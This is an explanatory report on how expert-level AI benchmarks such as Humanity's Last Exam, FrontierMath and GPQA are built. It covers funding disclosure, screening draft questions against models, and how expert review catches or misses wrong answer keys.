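These rules make checking harder. A mathematician unsure about a step would normally ask a colleague who works on the same topic, but here that colleague has to belong to the project. Humanity's Last Exam avoided much of this difficulty by publishing most of its questions and keeping a separate private set, though this lets any developer see the public ones.

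### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions, but the precautions led many contributors to believe that nobody outside Epoch AI would see their problems. Under the arrangement described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a set of 50 problems.

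Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI presented its model o3 on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support. The fifth, released on 20 December, thanked the company but did not explain its ownership of the problems or its access to them.

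The LessWrong post then made the complaint public. Its author argued that contractors should have known who was paying, and how the problems might help develop more capable AI, before deciding whether to take part. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied in the comments that the organisation had made a mistake. It had told some mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was funding the work, and had never named the lab. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote.

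Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later added that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract required secrecy only about OpenAI's identity and the details of the deal, which would have left Epoch AI free to tell every contributor from the start that an AI company was paying.

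Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since outsiders had no obvious way to check whether the company kept it. Other commenters pointed out that a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. It can run many experimental models on the problems and continue with the design that scores best, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models. Some readers were less worried. One thought OpenAI already had a vast supply of hard problems for training, and another expected the value of informing the public about AI progress to outweigh the harm.

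Epoch AI's main safeguard was a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI couldn't see, but this set was not ready when the dispute began. Besiroglu wrote as if it existed, while Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, said Epoch AI was still developing it and had not yet confirmed the 25% score OpenAI reported for o3. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate.

Later results on Tier 4 give some evidence on whether access helped. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, five of them among the 20 held back. It solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI hadn't seen and 11% of those that it had. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it held, the opposite pattern would be more likely. The numbers are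 too small to rule out a modest advantage, and they cover only one model.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and began contacting existing contributors individually. Its web page for the Berkeley meeting named OpenAI as the funder and described OpenAI's access. For the benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI kept sole ownership and obtained support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It also sells access to the verifiers to any party and uses the proceeds to expand the benchmark, though OpenAI has been the only buyer so far.

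## Screening draft questions against AI models

The quickest way to find out whether a draft question is hard for AI models is to test it on them. A model answers within minutes and costs much less than an expert, so organisers can discard easy drafts before review. Humanity's Last Exam tested drafts on several models, and FrontierMath's Tier 4 used a single model to decide who earned the $7,500 reward. But this screening also lets through drafts with wrong answer keys, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key and is marked wrong.

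### The screen on Humanity's Last Exam

Cesare Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who had two questions accepted, describes the process in his post *Humanity's last exam*. Writers entered a question and its answer separately on a web page, which sent only the question to three "basic" models. If all three answered incorrectly, the page sent it to two "advanced" models. If those also answered incorrectly, the writer could submit the question. This order probably saved money, because questions that a basic model could answer never reached the advanced ones.

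Phan and colleagues list six models for text-only questions: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The organisers tested questions with images on only four of these, because o1-mini and o1-preview could not read images. Ardito saw five models in autumn 2024, so the list probably changed during collection. GPT-4o also graded each response against the writer's key, and a grading mistake could let an easy draft through.

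The organisers allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice draft correctly, but none to answer an exact-match draft correctly, because lucky guesses would otherwise eliminate many good multiple-choice questions. Suppose six models can only guess, independently, at a hard question with five options. The question would pass 26% of the time if all six had to fail, and 66% of the time if one were allowed to succeed.

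The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, also gives a second wording of the multiple-choice rule, under which a draft passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. With five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time. One correct answer in six on a text question is 17%, so the draft passes under both wordings. One in four on an image question is 25%, so the draft fails under the second wording but passes under the first.

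The *Nature* paper gives the number of questions at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | Over 70,000 | |
| Submissions sent to human reviewers | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after review and revision | 6,000 | 46% |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 | 42% |

Some of the remaining candidates went into the private set. The 70,000 attempts include repeated tries at the same question, because a writer could change a draft and resubmit it. On average, writers made more than five attempts for each question that passed.

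### Why the screening models still score above zero

The models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam still scored above zero on the finished benchmark. The *Nature* paper reports scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. Phan and colleagues attribute the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

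Because a model's answers can vary between runs, it may correctly answer questions that it got wrong during screening. Suppose a model has no chance on 900 of 1,000 drafts and a 50% chance on each of the other 100. Screening removes the roughly 50 drafts it answers correctly. When testers run the same model on the remaining 950, it gets about 25 right, or 2.6%. Multiple-choice questions can raise scores further, because some pass screening even though a model answered them correctly, and that model may be right again. The models scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on exact-match ones.

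The organisers chose not to run the models again and drop every question that any of them now answered correctly. Each further run would have lowered the scores by removing sound questions that the models sometimes solve, while leaving in questions with wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

### Earlier test sets built to defeat a model

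Researchers who study language had been screening questions against models for several years. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues paid online workers to write sentences that a model would misjudge. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a second sentence definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each worker received a passage and one of these three labels, wrote a sentence to fit the label and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model chose the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.

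At least two other people then checked each sentence that had fooled the model. If a disagreement with the writer remained, Nie and colleagues discarded the sentence. After each round, they trained a stronger model on the workers' sentences, and the workers tried to fool that model in the next round.

*Beat the AI* (2020) used the same approach for questions about a passage of text, with three progressively stronger models. Dynabench (2021) is a platform where people can keep writing such questions against current models.

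AFLite, another method from this period, works on an existing set of questions, so nobody has to write new ones. It uses a trained model's numerical representation of each question to train many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, then removes the questions that most of them answer correctly. It repeats this on the remaining questions until it finds few easy ones to remove. Selecting questions this way is called adversarial filtering.

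A test set built against one model can be unfair to that model by exaggerating how far it trails others. The first-round test in Adversarial NLI contained only examples that a model called BERT had got wrong, so BERT scored 0% on it. RoBERTa, a later model that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data, scored 47.6%. On two ordinary tests of the same task, RoBERTa led BERT by only 1.3 and 4.1 percentage points.

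For the next two rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single version. These models still scored only about 20% on the tests built against them, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the workers had found weaknesses that all the versions shared.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to filter four test sets with each of 18 models in turn, then compared how the models ranked on the filtered sets. Filtering lowered scores for nearly all models. Most had scored between 80% and 90% on one of the inference tests, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

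However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Nearly every model ranked lower, and none ranked higher, when the filter came from the same original model. Stronger filters also selected questions on which the human labellers had disagreed more often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several models as filters may make the ranking less unfair, but they don't expect this to solve the problem of contentious questions.

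Humanity's Last Exam screened questions against models from three companies, which should have spread the handicap among them. The handicap still complicates comparisons with models that were not used in the screening. DeepSeek R1, which did not exist when experts wrote the questions, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, while o1 scored 8.0% on the full set. The difference is within the margin of error, but even a clear lead would not have shown that R1 was better. The handicap also exaggerates progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.6% and its successor Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%, partly because the organisers had removed questions that the older model could answer.

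### How screening concentrates wrong answer keys

Screening draft questions against AI models makes wrong answer keys more common among the questions that remain. This is a more lasting problem than unfairness to a few models, which matters less as newer models replace them.

Let *e* be the share of drafts that have a wrong key, *s* the chance that a sound draft passes the screen and *w* the chance that a wrong-key draft passes. As a share of all drafts, the wrong-key drafts that pass are *ew* and the sound drafts that pass are (1 − *e*)*s*. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is therefore

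*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*s*)

*w* is usually close to 100%, because a model can match a wrong key only by making the writer's mistake or by luck. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts if 10% have wrong keys and 98% of those pass.

| Chance that a sound draft passes | Wrong-key drafts that pass | Sound drafts that pass | Share of survivors with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 450 | 18% |
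| 20% | 98 | 180 | 35% |
| 5% | 98 | 45 | 69% |

Better models answer more of the sound drafts correctly, so fewer of those drafts pass the screen and *s* falls. Greater ability does not help a model match a wrong answer key, so drafts with wrong keys still pass. If an organiser repeats the same screen with newer models and equally careful writers, a higher share of the questions collected will therefore be faulty, unless someone checks the keys independently.

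The formula's denominator is the share of all drafts that pass, which organisers can observe. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts passed. If 3% of attempts had wrong answer keys and nearly all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the submissions that reached reviewers, or 53% if 10% of attempts had wrong keys. These figures are only illustrative because writers often made several attempts with one question and nobody recorded how many attempts had wrong keys.

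Adversarial NLI provides real data on the same effect. Nie and colleagues report how often the model disagreed with the writer's label and how often other people then confirmed that label. The figures below cover Wikipedia passages, which appeared in all three rounds.

| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Model disagreed and people confirmed the label | Share of disagreements without confirmation |
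|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 53% |

As the models improved, people confirmed a smaller share of the apparent failures, as the formula predicts. But an unconfirmed label isn't necessarily wrong. Workers also had more tries in the later rounds and may have written stranger sentences as the easy tricks stopped working.

The formula assumes that *e* and *w* stay the same while the models improve. But *e* may rise, because writers turn to harder material to stump better models and make more mistakes on it. And *w* can be well below 98%. On a multiple-choice question, models that guess will sometimes pick the option wrongly marked as correct. If the writer has repeated a common misconception, models that learned it from the same textbooks may give the same wrong answer, and the screen will remove the question.

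The screen can also help writers find their own mistakes. Ardito reports that in three cases the AI found a better answer than the one he had in mind. Suppose writers read the models' answers closely enough to correct or withdraw half of their faulty drafts. In the bottom row of the first table, 49 wrong-key drafts would then pass instead of 98, and their share of all passing drafts would fall from 69% to 52%. This large improvement would take no extra expert time, but it depends on writers treating a surprising answer as a possible correction when they are hoping the model will fail.

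### How writers adapt to the screen

Writers soon learn which questions the models can't answer. One writer, Ardito, began with group theory questions that a good undergraduate could solve, and the models solved them. They also solved questions based on notes from his master's degree. The basic models failed most of his harder questions, but o1 solved those on its first attempt.

He then turned to modular representation theory, the subject of his doctorate, and asked for calculations that relied on obscure theorems. Some of these questions passed the screening. He says they were not necessarily harder than the material from his master's degree, only less common. Later he tried Galois theory, a standard part of university algebra, expecting the models to struggle, but none of those questions passed. He attributes this to the training data containing plenty of Galois theory and very little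 about his specialism.

If he is right, the screen selects for rare topics as well as difficulty. That may be acceptable in a benchmark meant to test the limits of human knowledge, but readers may then mistake missing information for weak reasoning when a model scores low. Fewer experts can also check the answers to questions on rare topics.

Ardito also tried to trap models that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, by looking for a similar question on which the same guess would be wrong. This worked once and produced one of his two accepted questions. The trap arguably improved the question, because it separated models that reasoned correctly from those that guessed well.

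*Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, gives another contributor's account. The blogger, an economist, found that top models could interpret even unusually tricky tables of regression results. At his son's suggestion, he then asked for hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 4, for example, is 1^1 × 2^2 × 3^3 × 4^4, or 27,648. For some fairly low numbers, every model failed, although the calculation needs only repeated multiplication.

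Similar habits appeared in the earlier language projects. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) argues that workers explore many kinds of reasoning but eventually converge on whatever the current model finds hard, which in the first round seems to have included reasoning about numbers. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) recommends practice runs so that writers can form ideas about a model's weaknesses before collection starts. Such practice makes writing more efficient but ties the questions more closely to one model.

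A writer can also get a question past the screen by resubmitting it repeatedly. If the models solve a draft 90% of the time and the writer makes a trivial change to the wording after each rejection, the question has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The accepted version is no harder than the rejected ones, so the models will probably solve it when testers run them again.

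Larger changes can break the answer key. In the carbon-13 example, suppose the chemist replaces "cis" with "trans" in the cold version and forgets to update her key of 8. The two attached carbons are now placed symmetrically, so the eight atoms form four pairs even when the ring is frozen, and the correct answer is 4. The models answer 4, the judge marks them wrong, and the chemist concludes that she has found a hard question.

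Writers had reasons to keep trying. One accepted question was enough for authorship, but in its call for contributions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, CAIS promised a higher place in the author list to people with more accepted questions. Writers could also win prizes.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for science, blames this incentive for many of the faults in the finished benchmark. It reported that published evidence contradicted 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined, and argued that the need to defeat models had produced "gotcha" questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that the question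 was trivia, that oganesson is probably a solid and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it.

Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, also attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question and to the short reviews. The formula makes this explanation plausible. But FutureHouse examined only questions that had survived the whole process, so its results can't show how many errors the screen added to those that writers would have made anyway and reviewers missed.

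### What human reviewers could remove

The organisers had expected some writers to look for easy ways to defeat the models. Phan and colleagues say that human review was there partly to remove questions that defeated models without testing expert knowledge. In the call for questions, the organisers told writers to avoid trick questions and said that, as a rule of thumb, a question is probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate can understand what it is asking. They encouraged contributions only from people who had at least five years in a technical job or were at the level of a doctoral student or above.

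Reviewers rejected the hyperfactorial question as too simple, even though every model had got it wrong. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, the criteria also excluded straightforward calculations and questions that ordinary people could easily answer. Reviewers accepted a later question that the blogger submitted with a note explaining why it wasn't too simple.

Reviewers can recognise a question that is too simple by reading it, but they may have to solve a specialised question to spot a wrong answer key. Human review therefore addressed the complaint about tricks better than it addressed the concentration of wrong keys, although the oganesson question shows that some trivia got through as well. How far review reduced the concentration of wrong keys depends on how many reviewers worked through the answers.

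### Alternatives to requiring every model to fail

Accepting questions that some of the models answer correctly can lower the share of accepted questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 10% of drafts have wrong keys, and each of five models has an independent 50% chance of solving a sound draft. If all five models must fail for a draft to be accepted, only 3% of sound drafts pass, compared with 50% if three failures are enough. If 98% of drafts with wrong keys pass under either rule, they make up 78% of accepted questions when all five models must fail and 18% when three failures are enough. Real models often fail on the same questions, so the difference would be smaller. The mathematics benchmark written in Leipzig in 2026 used a threshold of three out of five models.

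When a model's answer matches the answer key, that is also evidence that the key is correct, especially if the answer is a long number or an unusual formula that a model is unlikely to match by chance. The economist often found that several models got his question wrong while at least one got it right, and the organisers' rule excluded such drafts. An organiser could set aside some places for questions that exactly one model solves, and check the questions that no model solves more thoroughly. However, accepting questions that one model solves means the benchmark starts with higher scores and reaches saturation sooner.

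Experts can instead check the answer keys before any model sees the questions, but changing the order doesn't by itself change the share of errors. Suppose the experts catch 80% of the wrong keys in the 1,000 drafts from the bottom row of the first table, and approve every sound question. After both the experts and the models have screened the drafts, in either order, about 20 questions with wrong keys and 45 sound ones remain, so about 30% of the final set is faulty.

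Expert review costs more before the model screen than after it, because the experts have to check all 1,000 drafts instead of the 143 that pass. If two expert validators each spend 15 minutes per draft at GPQA's average rate, reviewing first costs $50,000 and reviewing after the screen costs about $7,000. However, reviewing first lets the organiser lock the wording once the experts have approved it, so writers can't keep changing a question until the models fail. The experts also judge each question without knowing that every model disagreed with the answer key, which might otherwise lead them to expect an unusual answer.

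In either order, a strict screen requires a very accurate check. To bring the share of wrong keys down to 10% in this example, the experts would have to catch about 95% of them. Bonuses can also help. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), writers of inference questions earned a bonus only if the model got their example wrong and other people later confirmed its label.

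Organisers can also select questions without using AI models and judge difficulty by how often skilled people from other fields answer correctly, as GPQA did. The selection then puts no model at a disadvantage, and the share of sound drafts that pass doesn't fall each time a company releases a better model. But outsiders, like models, fail questions with wrong answer keys, so experts still need to check the questions. This method also takes more time, since each outsider on GPQA spent over half an hour on a question. And a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model trained on far more text than they have read, so models may do well on the benchmark from the start.

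## Having other experts answer or review each question

Screening drafts against AI models does not catch wrong answer keys, so organisers need other experts to find them. GPQA relied on expert validators who answered the questions without seeing the key. Humanity's Last Exam relied on expert reviewers who saw the key and explanation and scored each question against written criteria.

Blind answering and rubric review catch different faults. If a second expert answers a question without seeing the key and gives a different answer, even an organiser who knows nothing about the subject can see that the key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous. This check misses trivial questions, because both experts will agree on the answer. A reviewer with a rubric can reject a trivial question within a minute, but may accept a wrong key because the explanation sounds reasonable.

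Some organisers have experts both answer and review the questions. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of whether AI models can explain chemistry shown in images, eight chemists did both for a sample of 600 accepted questions. In a blind phase, at least five of the eight chose the answer in the key for 94% of the questions. The chemists also rated the questions from 1 to 5 on four points, including whether the wrong options were plausible and whether any other option was as defensible as the key.

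### How experts answered GPQA's questions

GPQA's writers checked each other's work by answering questions that other experts in the same science had written, so the organisers didn't need to recruit a separate group of validators.

The first expert validator answered the question and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question once before a second expert validator answered it. If the writer revised it, only the second validator had answered the final wording. The first validator's answer is still useful for finding faults, but it is weaker evidence that the revised question has one correct answer. Testing another revision would have required another expert who hadn't seen the answer key.

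Across all the questions collected, 65% of the validators' answers matched the key. The organisers read the comments on the other 35% and found that in a quarter of those cases the expert had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74%.

The other 26% are a mixture of faulty questions and questions on which the experts made mistakes they didn't recognise. GPQA's designer therefore treats 26% as a rough upper limit on the share of faulty questions in the full collection, and expects the real share to be lower.

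The Diamond subset excludes most of these doubtful cases by requiring that both experts match the answer key, or that one matches it and the other made a clear mistake. The designer estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. The share may be below 100% because an expert can match the key for the wrong reason. His intuition is that this is rare, and the only way he can think of to measure it is to have writers and validators compare their reasoning on each question.

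Later papers often shorten the rule. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe Diamond as the questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, which leaves out the questions that qualified despite an expert's mistake. They also say the 74% figure discounts questions that the experts found to be flawed, but the designer says the adjustment was for flaws in the experts' answers. The difference matters because flawed questions, unlike experts' mistakes, count against the dataset.

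### A faulty question that both experts accepted

One GPQA question still contained an error after other experts had checked it. It referred to the Kraus operators of a quantum state. Kraus operators are matrices that describe how a process such as noise changes a state, so they belong to the process rather than the state.

The first validator admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and said they liked the question a lot, but didn't mention the wording. The second validator noticed the faulty wording, explained the problem and supplied a corrected sentence. The writer had already used their only revision by then, so the uncorrected question went into the dataset. The error drew wider attention when people criticised the question on Twitter.

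The designer says the question also gave one of the operators incorrectly. Even so, a physicist who contacted him after the release could tell which option was meant to be correct. Any valid answer has to meet certain mathematical conditions, including that the total probability stays at 1. A physicist therefore doesn't need the operators in the question to reject an option whose probabilities add up to 1 − *p*/4.

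The question was therefore faulty but still answerable. Agreement between experts shows that they can work out which answer the writer intended, sometimes despite an error in the question. Such an error may be harmless for scoring models. It is a worse problem for studying how a model reasons, because a model that takes the wording literally may go wrong where an expert would silently correct the error.

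A second revision would have fixed the wording, and in this case it would have taken little work because the validator had already written the replacement. An organiser could allow late corrections that don't affect the answer and send the question to a new validator only if the answer might change.

### Rubric review on Humanity's Last Exam

The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam held graduate degrees in their fields and chose which submissions to review. Before starting, they had to look at at least ten examples that the organisers had reviewed. Phan and colleagues asked them to start with questions that had no reviews yet.

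Each question received one to three reviews in the first round. Each reviewer scored the question from 0 to 5 and wrote comments that the contributor could use to improve it. For the second round, the organisers picked the most thorough reviewers, who read the earlier comments and scored the better questions from 0 to 6. The organisers then made the final decision based on these reviews.

| Score | First round | Second round |
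|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discard | Discard |
| 1 | Needs major revisions or is too easy | Needs major revisions, or the reviewer is unsure |
| 2 | Borderline difficulty, needs some revisions | Needs minor revisions |
| 3 | Hard enough, but not graduate-level | Very basic, easily found online or artificially difficult |
| 4 | Graduate-level or hard enough | Uninteresting, or a model answered it correctly |
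| 5 | Top-notch | Good enough to include |
| 6 | Not used | Among the best in its category |

These scores reflect more than one quality. In the second round, an excellent question with a small formatting problem could get a 2, while a question that was hard only because it needed a calculator could get a 3. Averaging the scores or setting a simple cut-off would sometimes keep the wrong question, so the written comments matter as much as the scores.

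The criteria for the high scores also concern difficulty, interest and presentation, and none requires the reviewer to have confirmed the answer. First-round reviewers could choose "Unsure" if they weren't convinced that an answer was right, but the instructions asked them only to check that it made sense as a possible response. They could skip this check if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organisers estimated that a whole review would take three to five minutes.

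A wrong answer key can easily pass such a check. If the correct answer to a counting problem is 36, a key of 32 would also look plausible. Reviewers would more often catch a key of −4 or 7.5, since a count can't be negative or fractional.

Experts can also disagree about rubric scores. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of math problems about wireless communication, five specialists at doctoral or postdoctoral level screened 5,205 candidate questions. When two of them scored the same question on a five-point scale, their scores matched 32.5% of the time and were within one point of each other 79.6% of the time.

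A one-point difference between reviewers' scores can decide whether a question is accepted. When the scores were split into those below 3 and those of 3 or higher, pairs of specialists agreed in 64.1% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.164. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. *WirelessMathBench-XL* acknowledges that these records don't establish high reliability. If reviewers on Humanity's Last Exam were similarly inconsistent, the score of a question with only one review depended partly on which reviewer happened to pick it.

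### FrontierMath's peer review

FrontierMath's problems can take a specialist hours or days, so reviewers could not quickly answer them blind. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) describe in *FrontierMath* a peer review in which expert mathematicians checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty rating. Reviewers also checked that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics, and that it generally couldn't find the answer through a shortcut.

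FrontierMath's review was more demanding than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because reviewers had to check correctness. But Besiroglu and colleagues don't say whether reviewers solved a problem before reading the writer's solution. A reviewer who starts from the question alone is more likely to notice a condition the writer forgot to state.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found a similar error in the statement of one of the public sample problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Several models had been solving the problem correctly as written, but the answer key was for the problem the writer had intended. A reader who knows what a problem is supposed to ask can easily miss such an error.

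Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random subsample of problems again to estimate how many errors the review had missed. They found about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong answer keys and faults in the programs that check answers.

The second reviews must have missed many errors, since a later audit found what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. If 42% of the subsample had such errors too, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of them. The comparison is rough because the dataset had changed in the meantime, but it suggests that one more review of the same kind isn't enough to show that a set of very hard problems is nearly free of errors.

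### What two matching answers prove

How strongly a blind match supports a key depends on how often experts match correct keys and how often they match wrong ones. Suppose 20% of questions have wrong keys, and each validator matches a correct key 80% of the time and a wrong key 15% of the time. Overall, 67% of their answers would match the key, close to the 65% match rate on GPQA.

Suppose an organiser keeps only the questions where two validators' answers both match the key. If the validators' mistakes are independent, 64% of the 800 sound questions remain, or 512, along with 2.25% of the 200 questions with wrong keys, or between four and five. This reduces the share of questions with wrong keys from 20% to about 1%.

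Experts' mistakes are rarely independent, because the experts may have learned from the same books. Suppose each validator still matches a wrong key 15% of the time, but both match the same wrong key 10% of the time instead of 2.25%. Then 20 questions with wrong keys pass review and make up about 4% of the set.

| Condition for keeping a question | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share with wrong keys |
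|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| One validator matches | 640 | 30 | 4.5% |
| Two match, with independent mistakes | 512 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| Two match, with shared mistakes | 512 | 20 | 3.8% |

If the two validators tend to make the same mistakes, adding the second only reduces the share of wrong answer keys from 4.5% to 3.8%, and the organiser loses another 128 sound questions. A second validator is therefore more useful if they trained in a different research group from the first or would use a different method.

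GPQA's Diamond rule restores some of the lost questions. In this example, exactly one of the two validators matches the key on 256 of the sound questions. If half of the validators who got these wrong can identify a clear mistake they made, the rule restores 128 questions and the total rises to 640, the same as with one validator.

A validator who correctly chose C may concede too quickly after learning that the writer and another expert both chose B. If experts make mistakes independently, about 51 questions with wrong keys will have one validator who chose the same wrong answer as the writer. If the other validator wrongly concedes on a tenth of these, five more faulty questions get in, and the share of wrong keys rises from 0.9% to about 1.5%. Allowing validators to concede is still worthwhile for the organiser, provided that someone requires them to identify a specific mistake, such as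 a dropped minus sign, and doesn't accept a general admission of carelessness.

The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how many answer keys are wrong. A rate of 65% could mean that every key is correct and validators answer 65% of the questions correctly. It could also mean that 30% of the keys are wrong, and that validators match those keys 15% of the time and answer 86% of the remaining questions correctly. Someone has to investigate the disagreements to distinguish between these cases.

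### How experts agree on a wrong answer

Experts can agree on a wrong answer because they share a misconception. Suppose a chemist asks which element releases the most energy when an isolated atom gains an electron, and records fluorine as the answer. Fluorine attracts electrons more strongly than any other element in a chemical bond, so two busy colleagues may also answer fluorine. The correct answer is chlorine. A fluorine atom is so small that its other electrons strongly repel the added one, which reduces the energy released. A third chemist might make the same mistake, but looking up the measured values would reveal it.

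Multiple choice makes it easier for validators to agree with a wrong answer key. Suppose a physicist drops a factor of two and lists an energy of 6 joules as the correct option, when the true value is 12. None of the other three options is 12, and none is in joules. Two validators who calculate 12 may each assume they made a mistake and choose 6. The organiser then records two matches, even though both validators had evidence that the key was wrong. Asking them for their own answers before showing them the options would have exposed the error.

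Validators are less likely to match a wrong key when a question has no answer options. If they match a wrong numerical key only 1% of the time, one match in the earlier example leaves 0.3% of the keys wrong, a smaller share than two independent matches leave on multiple-choice questions. But a validator who makes the same mistake as the writer will still get the same wrong number.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on multi-stage data analyses, points out that agreement alone doesn't show that experts have applied the right rule. Its organisers added separate recalculations of the numbers to a blind expert review. The review was still useful because, in one part of it, most of the experts disagreed with the benchmark on four of 20 cases labelled as safe to proceed with and one of 40 labelled as reasons to stop.

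When an answer can't be recalculated, the organiser can at least compare the experts' reasoning. Two experts who reach the same answer by different methods are less likely to have made the same mistake. If both rely on the same theorem, the organiser can ask a third person to check that it applies.

### Finding a second expert in a narrow specialty

These checks depend on finding a second expert who has the time to do them. Experts agree readily when a question supplies everything they need. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), two pairs of experts judged insurance claims using the complete claim files and the rules to apply, without seeing the benchmark's decisions. The experts in each pair agreed with each other on about 91% of their judgements. A research question, by contrast, usually depends on knowledge that the question doesn't include.

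When Phan and colleagues had experts check samples of Humanity's Last Exam, in several cases only one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions drew on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders often can't verify from published work. The organisers included these questions to test knowledge that models can't easily find on the internet.

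Validators from a neighbouring specialty provide much weaker evidence. If they match a correct key only 40% of the time and the other assumptions stay the same, requiring two matches keeps only 128 of the 800 sound questions. About 3% of the remaining keys are wrong if mistakes are independent, and 14% if they are shared. The rule also discards the most specialised questions first, because validators from outside the specialty can't answer them. A benchmark built this way may therefore leave out knowledge that only a few people in a field have.

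For FrontierMath's Tier 4, Epoch AI brought specialists together in Berkeley. Participants were to prepare a problem about a technique from their own research and discuss its design with the colleagues whose research was closest to theirs. These discussions can quickly reveal a condition missing from a problem. However, a colleague who has heard the intended solution can no longer give a blind answer, so it would be better to have at least one colleague try the problem before the discussion starts.

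In some specialties, the writer may be the only available person who can solve the problem in a reasonable time. The organiser can then divide the solution into parts that more people are qualified to check. One mathematician checks that the writer has stated a theorem from the literature correctly, another checks the step that applies it, and a programmer recomputes a small case. None of them confirms the whole answer, so they can miss an error in how the parts fit together.

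### More checks or more questions

Every hour that experts spend on checking is an hour they can't spend on writing. Suppose an organiser has 1,000 hours of expert time. Writing a question takes 30 minutes and each blind answer takes 15, as in the rough breakdown for GPQA. With the earlier assumptions and independent mistakes, the organiser can choose between these sets:

| Validators per question | Questions written | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept |
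|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| One | 1,333 | 853 | 40 |
| Two | 1,000 | 512 | 4.5 |

A larger set makes scores more precise. The standard error measures how much a score depends on which questions happened to be chosen. For a model that gets half the questions right, it is about 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 questions and 2.2 with 517. Adding questions doesn't reduce the scoring error caused by wrong answer keys. With no validators, a model that knew every answer would still score only about 80%.

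The best choice therefore depends on how good the models are. A few wrong answer keys hardly affect the comparison when the leading models score 5%, so an organiser may prefer broad coverage. Once they score 90%, the unchecked set is useless for telling them apart. An organiser who expects models to improve quickly should pay for the second validator at the start, or keep enough money to check the questions later.

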